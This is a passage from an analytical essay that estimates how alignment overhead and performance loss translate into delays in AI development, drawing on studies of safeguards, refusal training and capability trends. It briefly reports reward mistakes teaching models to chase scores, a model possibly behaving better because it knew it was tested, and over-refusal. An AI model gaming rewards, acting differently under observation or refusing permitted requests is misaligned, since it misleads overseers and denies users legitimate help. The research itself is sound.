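| Forbidden shortcuts | Both | Money can buy private machines to replace rented ones, but replacing a forbidden method may take a new idea |
| Human checks on a running system | Mostly serial | Reviewers can share unrelated events, but must understand some events before the next can happen |

Under an annual cap, every row adds time. The purchasable rows add time because they are paid for from the same yearly budget. Without a cap, the purchasable rows mostly disappear from M and the serial rows remain.

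This makes Yudkowsky's proposition bolder than it looks. He gave his two projects similar computing power but set no limit on staff, so the careful project can avoid some of the delay by hiring more people. By the COCOMO formula, a project that can hire freely takes 50% longer only when it has about 3.4 times as much work. Someone who doubts that alignment more than triples the work can still accept the 50% figure, but only if they expect much of the delay to be serial.

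### What AI research agents can shorten

AI agents now do some alignment research, and they are quickest where a computer can score the result. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents a problem that stands in for humans supervising AIs smarter than themselves. A weak model labels examples, and the aim is to train a stronger model on those labels as well as if they were correct. A score of 0 means the stronger model does no better than the weak one, and 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

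*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents working on ten problems in small models, including deception and flattery. Experienced researchers had also proposed ideas for seven of the problems, and on those the agents' best method overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents because the humans had up to eight hours each and no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150. The agents were fast because each attempt took about half an hour of training and they could start the next one without waiting for a person. Repeated adjustments still have to happen one after another, but each round is much shorter.

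A capped budget also buys more hours of work from agents than from people. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, so $10 million would buy about 67,000 hours of their time. At the $22 an hour that Wen and colleagues spent on each agent, including computing power, the same sum would buy about 455,000 agent-hours.

These savings may not carry over to production systems. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They suspected they had applied the idea badly. They also concluded that the bottleneck was moving from coming up with and testing ideas to designing good measures of success.

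Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the most important judgements have no such measure. Somebody has to decide whether all the evidence together shows that a new system is safe enough to use, and human judgement on such questions is unreliable in ways that people don't notice. More agents add less certainty than their number suggests, because agents that share training data and methods tend to make the same mistakes, so even a thousand that agree may all be wrong.

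The plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine also proceeds in sequence. One generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe, and only then does the next generation begin work on its successor. Agents can shorten the research in each step, but the steps still have to happen in order. If people have to check the conclusion each time, those checks and slower approvals could make up most of the remaining delay.

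Agents speed up the baseline project too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Different analyses of the tests gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

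Whether M rises or falls depends on which work gets faster. Suppose a baseline project takes four years and alignment adds two, so M is 1.5, and agents then halve the baseline to two years. If the extra two years consist of human review that agents can't shorten, the aligned project takes four years and M rises to 2. If they consist of research that a computer can score, and agents do it twenty times faster, the aligned project takes 2.1 years and M falls to 1.05.

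Money remains a limit either way, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If agents multiplied a project's research labour by ten while its computing power for experiments stayed the same, it would progress only about 3.5 times as fast. Tadepalli argues that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, compared with METR's figure of 80%, because Anthropic's computing power for research has also grown. If he is right, a project with a fixed budget would gain less from agents than Anthropic has.

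### Whether $10 million a year is enough

Ofer's cap of $10 million a year would pay for about 33 full-time researchers at $150 an hour, with nothing left for computers. Suppose that training a leading model takes 10²⁶ operations, and that a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. The training run would then cost about $140 million, or fourteen years of Ofer's budget, not counting researchers, experiments or failed attempts.

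In the simple derivation, a small budget does not raise M, because it slows both projects by the same factor. But a real project must pay standing costs every year, such as security and basic staff, before it makes any progress. Suppose these are $4 million a year for the baseline project and $7 million for the aligned one, which has to run its own secure machines and keep people on hand to monitor them. On $10 million a year, the baseline project has $6 million left for research and the aligned project has $3 million, so M is 2 even if both have the same amount of research to do. On $1 billion a year, the same standing costs would make M about 1.003.

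If the aligned project's standing costs reach $10 million, it never finishes and M is infinite. If the baseline project's standing costs also reach $10 million, neither project finishes and M is undefined, because it would be one infinite time divided by another.

A large training run can cause the same problem. A team might be unable to spread a $140 million run over fourteen years on a few machines, because the model may not fit on them. It could save up and rent a large cluster in the fourteenth year, but only if the cap lets it carry money over, which Ofer didn't specify. If it can't carry money over, the baseline project never reaches AGI in a static world, though in a changing world cheaper chips might eventually bring the run within its budget.

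Raising the cap to what a leading company spends would let the baseline project finish, but it could also take the aligned project past the point where more money helps. In the example based on Soares's model, M was 6 with 40 people and 25 with 200. An estimate of M for $10 million a year therefore doesn't apply at $10 billion, even if nothing else changes.

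## Compute overhead and its conversion into delay

The cost of alignment is easiest to measure in the computing part of the budget. A company can run a model with and without a safeguard and compare the bills. The ratio between them is the compute overhead, k. To turn k into a delay, we also need to know how fast AI gets cheaper to build.

### Counting extra answers

Leike prefers to measure lost performance by the extra computing power needed to restore it, which gives an overhead directly. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* expresses this as a percentage. One way to use the extra power is best-of-n, in which the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the best. Best-of-2 takes twice the computing power, so if the aligned model always needs best-of-2 to restore its lost performance, the tax is 100% and k is 2.

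If a model needs best-of-4 on a tenth of its tasks, the tax is 30%, not the 40% that Leike's post gets by multiplying 4 by 10%. The model would have written one of the four answers anyway, so only three are extra. Out of a hundred tasks, ninety take one answer and ten take four, which makes 130 answers instead of 100, so k is 1.3.

This measure works only if extra attempts help. They don't help if the model never finds the right answer, and they help little if the developer can't tell which answer is best. In either case, k may have no finite value for that task.

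An overhead also applies only to the work that incurs it. Leike imagined AI systems doing alignment research that would normally cost 1% as much as developing the next model. A 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11% of the development cost. But he warned that taxes could compound if each generation of AI carried its own tax and also aligned the next. Four generations with a 25% overhead each would compound to a k of 2.4.

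### Christiano's 10% steps

In a discussion with Kokotajlo about the three kinds of competitiveness, Christiano went further and said he usually thought of performance and cost as a single measure, "competitive with X% overhead", because a developer can nearly always trade one for the other. He pointed out that even for nuclear weapons, you could ask how much more an equally destructive bombing campaign would cost with conventional explosives.

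He thought this worked best for small differences. If someone sensibly spent a thousand times more on a technology, it would change in ways nobody can foresee. For larger differences, he proposed lining up a series of technologies, each about 10% better value than the last, and counting the steps between them. About 24 steps make a tenfold difference and about 72 make a thousandfold one.

Kokotajlo agreed that performance and cost usually trade off, but thought the chance that AI would be an exception was large enough to justify treating them separately. The exchange rate between them also depends on what people want the AI for. He suggested that in an economy that AI agents gradually take over, doubling a system's intelligence might be worth as much as cutting its price to a quarter. In a struggle between a few powerful factions, where the cleverest adviser decides the outcome, it might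 be worth as much as cutting the price to a hundredth. A method that halves a system's intelligence would then have an overhead of 4 in the first case and 100 in the second.

Christiano's target for IDA was an overhead of about 10%. He thought this might be possible if judging the model's behaviour during training took little computing power compared with the training itself. Each judgement can take a lot of computing power if only a small share of attempts are judged. For example, if judging an attempt takes five times as much computing power as making it, but the developer judges only 2% of attempts, the overhead is 10%. Christiano called it a big open question whether this could work. He said that how soon IDA would be available was a separate matter, which depended on how fast researchers figured out how to do it.

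### What safeguards cost today

Companies have measured the overhead of some safeguards they already use. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a safeguard from Anthropic that adds two smaller language models, called classifiers, to Claude. One reads the user's request, and the other reads Claude's answer as it appears and cuts it off if it seems likely to help someone make a chemical weapon. In automated tests, the system with classifiers refused over 95% of attempts to trick it into helping, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised the computing power needed to run the system by 23.7%, for a k of about 1.24. The share of ordinary requests refused also rose by 0.38 percentage points, and extra computing power would not restore those answers.

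OpenAI's figure is similar. According to *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some launches. Measured against the other 84%, that is an overhead of up to 16/84, or about 19%.

This overhead can fall quickly. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to put a filter that needs little computing power in front of one that needs much more. The first filter dismisses the great majority of harmless cases and passes only the doubtful ones to the second. A linear probe works well as the first filter because it applies a simple formula to numbers that the model has already computed while writing its answer. In tests on exchanges related to weapons, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found that probes backed by a small classifier needed a hundredth of the computing power of running that classifier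 on everything, and could resist attacks better. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, put the overhead of Anthropic's filter at roughly 1%. They have also designed a chip for small models like these, and estimate that it would return a result about 38 times as fast as a leading general-purpose chip, though nobody has manufactured it yet.

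Most of these safeguards protect against people who misuse a model. A company whose model was trying its best to do what users wanted would need them even more, so most of their overhead isn't an alignment cost by Christiano's definition. They do give an idea of how much compute it takes for one model to check everything another writes. Checking for dishonesty could take about as much, or far more if the checker has to redo the work to tell whether the answer is true.

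### How long an overhead takes to wait out

In a static world where computing power is the only cost, M equals k under an annual cap. In practice, researchers keep finding better methods, so the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. If g is 6, a capability that takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations today will take 10²⁵ in a year.

Suppose the baseline project finishes after T years, when the training run it needs has become just small enough for its budget. The aligned project needs k times as much computing power, so it has to wait until better methods have reduced the requirement by a further factor of k. After d years they have reduced it by a factor of g^d. Setting g^d equal to k gives

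d = ln k / ln g, and so M = 1 + ln k / (T × ln g).

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated g at about 6 by putting the scores of many models on a single scale. For a baseline project of four years, this gives:

| Overhead (k) | Extra wait | M | M in a static world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.5 months | 1.03 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 4.6 months | 1.10 | 2 |
| 10 | 15 months | 1.32 | 10 |
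| 100 | 31 months | 1.64 | 100 |

A hundredfold overhead would make a four-year project take 400 years if methods stayed the same, but less than seven if they improve this fast. The wait grows with the logarithm of k, so each of Christiano's 10% steps adds the same amount, about 19 days. For the same reason, the compounding that worried Leike is milder when measured in time. Four generations with a 25% overhead each would each add six weeks.

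The formula is also relevant to a debate about whether "alignment tax" is the right way to think about the problem. In Vivek Hebbar's list of the situations we might be in, the tax matters a great deal if we can build aligned AGI with an overhead between 1% and 100x and several rivals are competing. It doesn't matter if it is below 0.001%, or if the leading group is so far ahead that it can absorb the overhead and use its AI to end the danger before anyone catches up. In Hebbar's remaining cases, alignment isn't solved, either because nobody knows how to do it with any realistic amount of computing power or because the known method needs 2 to 25 orders of magnitude more computing power than an unaligned system.

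With g at 6, an overhead of 0.001% delays development by about three minutes, and an overhead of 1% delays it by two days. A hundredfold overhead adds two and a half years, which a determined government might accept. An overhead of 25 orders of magnitude would add 32 years, but only if methods kept improving sixfold every year throughout, which nobody has good reason to expect. If no alignment method exists, k is undefined and we can't calculate a delay.

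Hebbar noted that people who expect alignment to go straight from unsolved to nearly free will see taxes as a side issue, while people who think we are already in the range from 1% to 100 times will see competition as the main problem. We can't use the formula to tell which group is right, because it takes k as an input.

### Delays that overlap or shrink

The wait for cheaper computing power doesn't always add to the other delays. Suppose that inventing the aligned method delays a project by a year, and that the research needs few machines. Over that year, the computing power needed for the final training run falls sixfold, so any overhead up to 6 adds no further delay. For a four-year project with a k of 2, M is 1.25. Adding the 4.6-month wait to the year of research would have given 1.35.

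A project can also train for longer instead of waiting. If the baseline's last training run takes three months and k is 2, the aligned project could start its run on the same day and finish three months late, compared with 4.6 months if it waited. If k is 10, its best plan would be to wait ten months for better methods and then train for nearly seven, finishing about 14 months late instead of 15.

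A leading company might not have to wait. At the prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. If alignment doubled that, a company that spends $10 billion a year could cover the difference with about five days' spending, provided it could get enough computers. The formula applies best to a project whose final run uses nearly its whole budget.

### How fast the requirement falls

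The value of g is uncertain enough to change the answer by a factor of two or more. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects several estimates. One uses data from 231 language models built between 2012 and 2023 and finds that the computing power needed in pretraining halves every 8.4 months, which makes g about 2.7. Another is that better methods cut the cost of running a model with a given score on a difficult science test by a factor of 3.2 a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates g at about 3.5 from METR's measurements of the tasks that AI agents can do.

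| Estimate | g | Wait if k is 2 | Wait if k is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 | 8.4 months | 28 months |
| Running costs at a fixed score | 3.2 | 7.1 months | 24 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 | 6.6 months | 22 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 4.6 months | 15 months |

The range within each estimate is also wide. Whitfill and colleagues' 95% interval runs from 1.9 to 37, so by their figures alone a tenfold overhead could mean a delay of eight months to three and a half years.

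For a safeguard that runs alongside a finished model, the relevant rate of progress is the one for running costs. At a 3.2-fold improvement per year, Anthropic's 23.7% overhead was equivalent to about two months of progress. Running the model with its classifiers cost about as much as running it without them would have cost two months earlier. This delay is in price, and doesn't mean that the capability itself arrived two months late.

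Prices for a given capability have fallen much faster than any of these rates, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the test and the score. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* explains that those figures also reflect cheaper chips, changes in pricing, and companies spending more on training to make their models cheaper to run. Some of this would help a capped project, because its cap is in dollars. If methods improve sixfold a year and a dollar also buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, the combined g is 8.4, and the wait for a tenfold overhead falls from 15 months to 13.

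### When a small team benefits

A team with $10 million a year contributes very little to worldwide progress, so its g depends on what it can get from other people. It benefits when they publish a method, release a model that anyone can download, or lower the price of renting chips. It gets nothing from a discovery that a leading company keeps secret, unless someone else makes it later. If g is 6 for the whole field, it might be 3 for such a team, which would raise the wait for a tenfold overhead from 15 months to 25.

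A small budget can also limit a team's savings, because many improvements save little computing power in small training runs and a lot in large ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each word, might cut the computing requirement by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. At the prices assumed earlier, a team that spent its entire annual budget of $10 million on one run could buy about 7 × 10²⁴ operations. After salaries and experiments, its runs would be much smaller, and so would its savings.

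The same effect can inflate the published rates. Companies probably measure progress by comparing the computing power used to train this year's model with what last year's methods would have needed to match it. This year's model is usually bigger, so the new methods get the benefit of the larger scale. In another of Davidson's invented examples, a gain of about 3 times a year shrinks to 2.5 when both sets of methods get last year's computing power. Davidson thinks the bias is small for companies that check every few months. A capped team can't keep increasing the size of its runs, so it should use the lower figure.

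The delay also depends on how much progress carries over to the aligned method. Suppose the aligned method starts with an overhead of 2 and its requirement falls threefold a year, while the requirement for unaligned methods falls sixfold. The overhead k then doubles every year and reaches 32 when the baseline project finishes after four years. At threefold a year, the aligned project needs another 3.2 years, which makes M 1.79 instead of 1.10. This could happen if most researchers work on the unaligned method, which is a reason to be careful with any k measured at the start of a project. The overhead could also shrink, since the compute needed for Anthropic's classifiers seems to have fallen much faster than for AI in general.

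### If computing power grows more slowly

So far we have treated g as set by the outside world, but somebody has to produce the progress behind it. Whitfill and colleagues asked how slower growth in computing power would affect AI. They used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025 this horizon doubled about every seven months, while the computing power behind the models also grew exponentially.

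Their theory has two parts:

Y = F(A × C), and dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Y is the time horizon, C is the computing power used to train the model, and A is the quality of the methods, so A × C is how much training the model has effectively had. The other equation describes how methods improve. E is the computing power that researchers use for experiments, and λ determines how much additional experiments help. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find as methods get better, so researchers need more and more experiments to keep improving at the same rate.

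They then assumed that training and experiments take steady shares of the total. Since the horizon and computing power had both grown at steady rates, it follows that their growth rates are proportional, so if the growth rate of computing power halves, the horizon's does too.

The theory predicts that, for models built with the same methods but different amounts of computing power, a graph of horizon against training on logarithmic scales should be a straight line, with the same slope for every family of models. Whitfill and colleagues tested this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the groups they compared, and 95% after they corrected for the larger Llama models having too little training text for their size. They didn't consider this decisive. They had only two families, they estimated most of the horizons from other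 tests, and the line flattened slightly at the top. Other theories could also produce a straight line.

The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing power, in which growth slows from about 2028. If the old trend continued, AI would complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2029. With the slowdown, it would do so in 2033. Reaching 80% reliability on month-long tasks would take seven years longer than on the old trend. This harder milestone is delayed more because AI would have reached it later anyway, so more of the remaining progress takes place in the slow period.

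With human researchers added to the model, halving the growth of computing power reduced the growth of the horizon by about 45%, close to the original 50%. But allowing the line to keep flattening increased the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

The same theory ties g to the growth of experiments. If that growth halved across the industry, ln g would halve and every wait in the tables would double, so a tenfold overhead would mean a delay of 31 months instead of 15. If computing power stopped growing everywhere, methods would improve more and more slowly, and g would fall towards 1. A team with capped computing power can make up for a large overhead by waiting only because other people's computing power is not capped.

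The theory deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI systems become so good at research that methods improve faster and faster even with a fixed amount of computing power. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledged that people could reasonably dispute this exclusion, and said that their model holds only while computing power remains the bottleneck.

Progress has been faster than Whitfill and colleagues forecast. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. If that continues, models will complete month-long tasks, about 167 hours of work, around September 2027, well before the 2029 date they gave for a world with no slowdown. This doesn't disprove the theory, because computing power for research has also grown quickly, but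 it makes the 2033 date look very late.

By contrast, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that were the most capable available. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Kaplan thought a company might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research.

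This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that training and experiments grow together, but it fits the idea that experiments drive progress. Kaplan still called computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need so much of it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. If he is right, an overhead on every experiment matters more than it used to, while an overhead on the final training run matters less.

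### A delay that ends and a slowdown that lasts

An overhead on the final run delays a project once, whereas taking computing power away from research can slow it every year. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how companies could do this deliberately. They propose that each company publish, perhaps every two weeks, how it divides its computing power, and that an outside auditor check the figures. In their example, a company normally puts 66% into capabilities research and cuts this to 20% when it agrees to slow down.

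We can compare this cut, which leaves a bit less than a third of the research computing power, with an overhead of the same size. If an aligned system takes 3.3 times the computing power in its final run, then with a g of 6 the project waits eight months. For the cut, we can use the model that Tadepalli applied to Anthropic, in which the speed of progress depends on research computing power raised to the exponent 0.45. With the same researchers, the company would progress at 58% of its old speed.

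| | Four-year project | Ten-year project |
|---|---|---|
| Final run needs 3.3 times the computing power | 8 months late, M = 1.17 | 8 months late, M = 1.07 |
| Capabilities research cut from 66% to 20% | 34 months late, M = 1.71 | 85 months late, M = 1.71 |

M is the same for both projects, so it is a better summary of the cut than the delay in months. The delay is the better summary of the overhead.

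Whitfill and colleagues' equations give a different result for the cut if the company's total computing power keeps growing. If it grows fourfold a year, then after about ten months 20% of the new total equals 66% of the old one. The slower research has also left easier ideas undiscovered, so the company's pace recovers, and it ends up about ten months behind where it would have been. In their model, the cut causes a lasting slowdown only if computing power stops growing, as it would for a project with a fixed budget and no cheaper chips. The disagreement is over whether ideas get harder to find as methods improve.

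Neither figure is necessarily an alignment cost. Dean and Larsen count any work that makes AI more capable as capabilities research, even if it also makes AI safer, so the cut would include some alignment research. Most of the computing power their company takes from research goes to its customers, whose share rises from about a fifth to 51%. The company's next model would arrive later, but it would be better aligned only if someone used the extra time to align it.

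## Performance gaps and their conversion into delay

Extra computing power can sometimes restore the performance lost to alignment, but in most experiments researchers don't try this. They test a model, give it alignment training, test it again and report how far the score fell. To use that gap in an estimate of M, we have to work out how much extra development time the aligned model would need to match its original score.

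### Scores before and after training

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits Askell and colleagues with the first study of the effect, in 2021. Soon afterwards, OpenAI researchers training the first InstructGPT saw scores fall on some standard tests of question answering and translation. According to *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, they recovered most, but not all, of the loss by mixing some of the original pretraining data into the alignment training.

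For a while, the performance loss from alignment training seemed likely to disappear as models grew. Anthropic researchers reported in a 2022 paper, quoted in the LessWrong post *The case for a negative alignment tax*, that this training made large models more capable and reduced performance only in models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

Models that reason at length before answering brought the problem back. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, tested three of them, each with 32 billion parameters. All three began as the same Qwen model, which other teams had then trained to reason. Huang and colleagues trained each one to refuse harmful requests, using one of two sets of 1,000 examples. In the first set, DirectRefusal, every harmful question comes with the same kind of short thought and a flat refusal. In the second, SafeChain, the examples contain long chains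 of reasoning. The results for one of the models, s1.1-32B, were:

| Version of the model | AIME24 (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate science) | MATH500 (mathematics) | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
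| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it reduced ability by more than the reasoning training had added. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered the average score by seven points. Some of these differences are small in absolute terms. The fall from 40% to 30% on AIME24, for example, is three questions out of 30.

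The other two models show that a bigger loss in performance doesn't always make a model safer. With SafeChain, DeepSeek32B lost one point on GPQA, and its harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO32B lost eight points and became no safer.

Huang and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek32B lost little performance because a larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain examples, so they resembled its own reasoning. Other researchers have since tried to reduce the loss. One method described in *Mitigating Safety Tax* filters safety examples taken from an existing reasoning model, and another freezes the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty, and finally rewards the model for answers that a computer can check. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning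 with Large Language Models* (2025), merging, which blends the parameters of different versions of a model, did better than the other remedies in an earlier comparison. The survey adds that even the methods that helped left a slight loss.

All of these experiments measure refusals, which are only a small part of alignment. One of the "harmful" questions that Huang and colleagues print is a request for a Spanish swear word. A model could refuse every question in the test and still flatter its users or lie about its work, and correcting this might reduce its ability much more or not at all.

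### From a gap to months

If AI improves steadily on some scale, the delay is the size of the gap divided by the rate of improvement:

delay = gap / progress per month.

METR's time horizons grow by doubling, so on that scale we have to count the gap in doublings. Kinniment and colleagues found that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which gives

delay = 3.6 months × log₂(unaligned horizon / aligned horizon).

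| Unaligned horizon | Aligned horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours | 20 hours | 1.6 months |
| 27 hours | 13.5 hours | 3.6 months |
| 27 hours | 2.7 hours | 12 months |

The same gap meant a longer delay when progress was slower. *METR Time Horizons*, another LessWrong post, calculated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. At the older rate, a model with half the time horizon of another was nearly eight months behind it.

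ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that changes both models' horizons by the same factor cancels out of their ratio. Random errors don't cancel, and they could easily account for the difference between 20 and 27 hours.

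A delay in months at the industry's pace still has to be converted into a value for M. A project with a capped budget in a static world would improve much more slowly than the industry, which spends more every year. But if each doubling takes a project the same amount of time, M doesn't depend on the pace. Suppose the baseline project has to double its horizon six times, from 27 hours to about ten months of work, and alignment always halves the horizon. The aligned project then needs a seventh doubling, so M is 7/6, or about 1.17, whether a doubling takes 3.6 months or three years.

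The other common scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on any benchmark follows an S-shaped curve that depends on how far the model's capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. It then finds the capabilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. The units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

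Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, and 机器之心 reports the scores that Kaplan published. They rose by 10.5 points in the eight months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025). Anthropic's unreleased models gained another 10.5 points in the three months between August and November 2026. If alignment training lowered a model's score by five points, the model would have been 3.8 months behind at the earlier rate and 1.4 months at the later one.

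The later rate comes from three months at one company, so it may not last. The trend had changed once before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best score nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared. The scores are also imprecise, and Epoch AI's range of 149 to 157 for GPT-5.2 is wider than the five-point gap in the example.

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*. Dividing a gap by a rate only works if a point means the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale, and he argues that no measure of AI has this property. The intervals on Epoch AI's index depend on the shape of the assumed curve. If an hour on METR's scale always meant the same amount of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all the progress before it.

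We can avoid part of this problem by using dates. If the aligned model scores as well as the best model did in March, its delay is the time since March, whatever a point on the scale represents. The scale only has to rank models correctly. The estimate is less precise when companies release few models, because the best score then stays the same for months before jumping. This method also uses only past scores, so a forecast still has to assume something about future progress.

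### Where the conversion fails

Near the top of a test's range, a small gap in scores can convert into a very long delay. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. At that rate, a gain of 1.5 points took little more than a month. GPT-4o then scored 88.7% in 2024 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, so the same gain took about a year. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, which gives these figures, about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. Using MMLU for the conversion today would therefore make a trivial loss in performance look like a very long delay.

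Other gaps never close, because the developer intends them. Leike's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, whose safety measures made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Competitors with fewer restrictions won more users, though he noted that the products differed in other ways. A later version with the same restrictions would refuse the same requests even if its pictures were better. If the stated capability includes fulfilling those requests, the aligned project never reaches it and M is infinite; otherwise, the refusals add nothing to M.

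Different scales can also rank models differently. Kaplan compared models by their index scores and by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training, so lower is better. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than o3, 0.876 compared with 0.902, but scored only 137 on Anthropic's index, while o3 scored 149. GPT-4o had almost the same loss as o3, at 0.904, but scored 127. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

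To turn these differences into months, we also need to know how fast loss was falling. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates that it fell by about 0.022 a year for OpenAI's models from 2022 to early 2026. For the index, we can use Anthropic's rate from 2024 to 2025.

| Comparison | By pretraining loss | By index score |
|---|---|---|
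| o3 and GPT-4o | o3 is 1 month ahead | o3 is 17 months ahead |
| o3 and GPT-4.5 | o3 is 14 months behind | o3 is 9 months ahead |

Since February 2026, OpenAI's loss has fallen seven times faster, by about 0.156 a year. At that rate, o3 would be two months behind GPT-4.5 instead of fourteen. Loss is a poor measure of how much alignment training reduces performance, because companies measure it before most of that training begins.

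Progress on benchmarks may also be faster than progress on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on METR's horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If the horizon on real work doubled only once a year, a model with half the horizon would be a year behind rather than 3.6 months.

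### Methods chosen at the start

Testing a model before and after training compares two versions of it, so the test can't detect a cost that both versions share. In Ofer's thought experiment, the aligned project has to use narrow IDA from the beginning, so it never produces an unaligned version to compare with. Most of the delay would come from inventing the method.

The test can also overstate the delay from alignment. Huang and colleagues' DirectRefusal training took ten minutes on eight chips. A developer who saw its scores would try something else, and training on the SafeChain examples, which reduced ability far less, took only fifteen minutes. A thirty-point loss that a team can mostly recover in an afternoon affects M much less than a one-point loss that takes three years of research to avoid.

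Kaplan describes an early choice that may affect alignment. Anthropic gave four models its later training at about the same time, then ran an automated test for misaligned behavior, on which a lower score is better. Scores improved with the size and strength of the pretrained model, from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan's explanation is that a more capable pretrained model generalizes better from its alignment training. Heavy reinforcement learning risks making alignment worse, because Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and a mistake in the rewards of even one can teach a model to chase scores.

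He called this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. But if he is right, an aligned project might choose a larger pretrained model and less reinforcement learning than the baseline project. This would take more computing power and time, which would not appear in a comparison of scores before and after alignment training.

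### Can alignment make a project faster?

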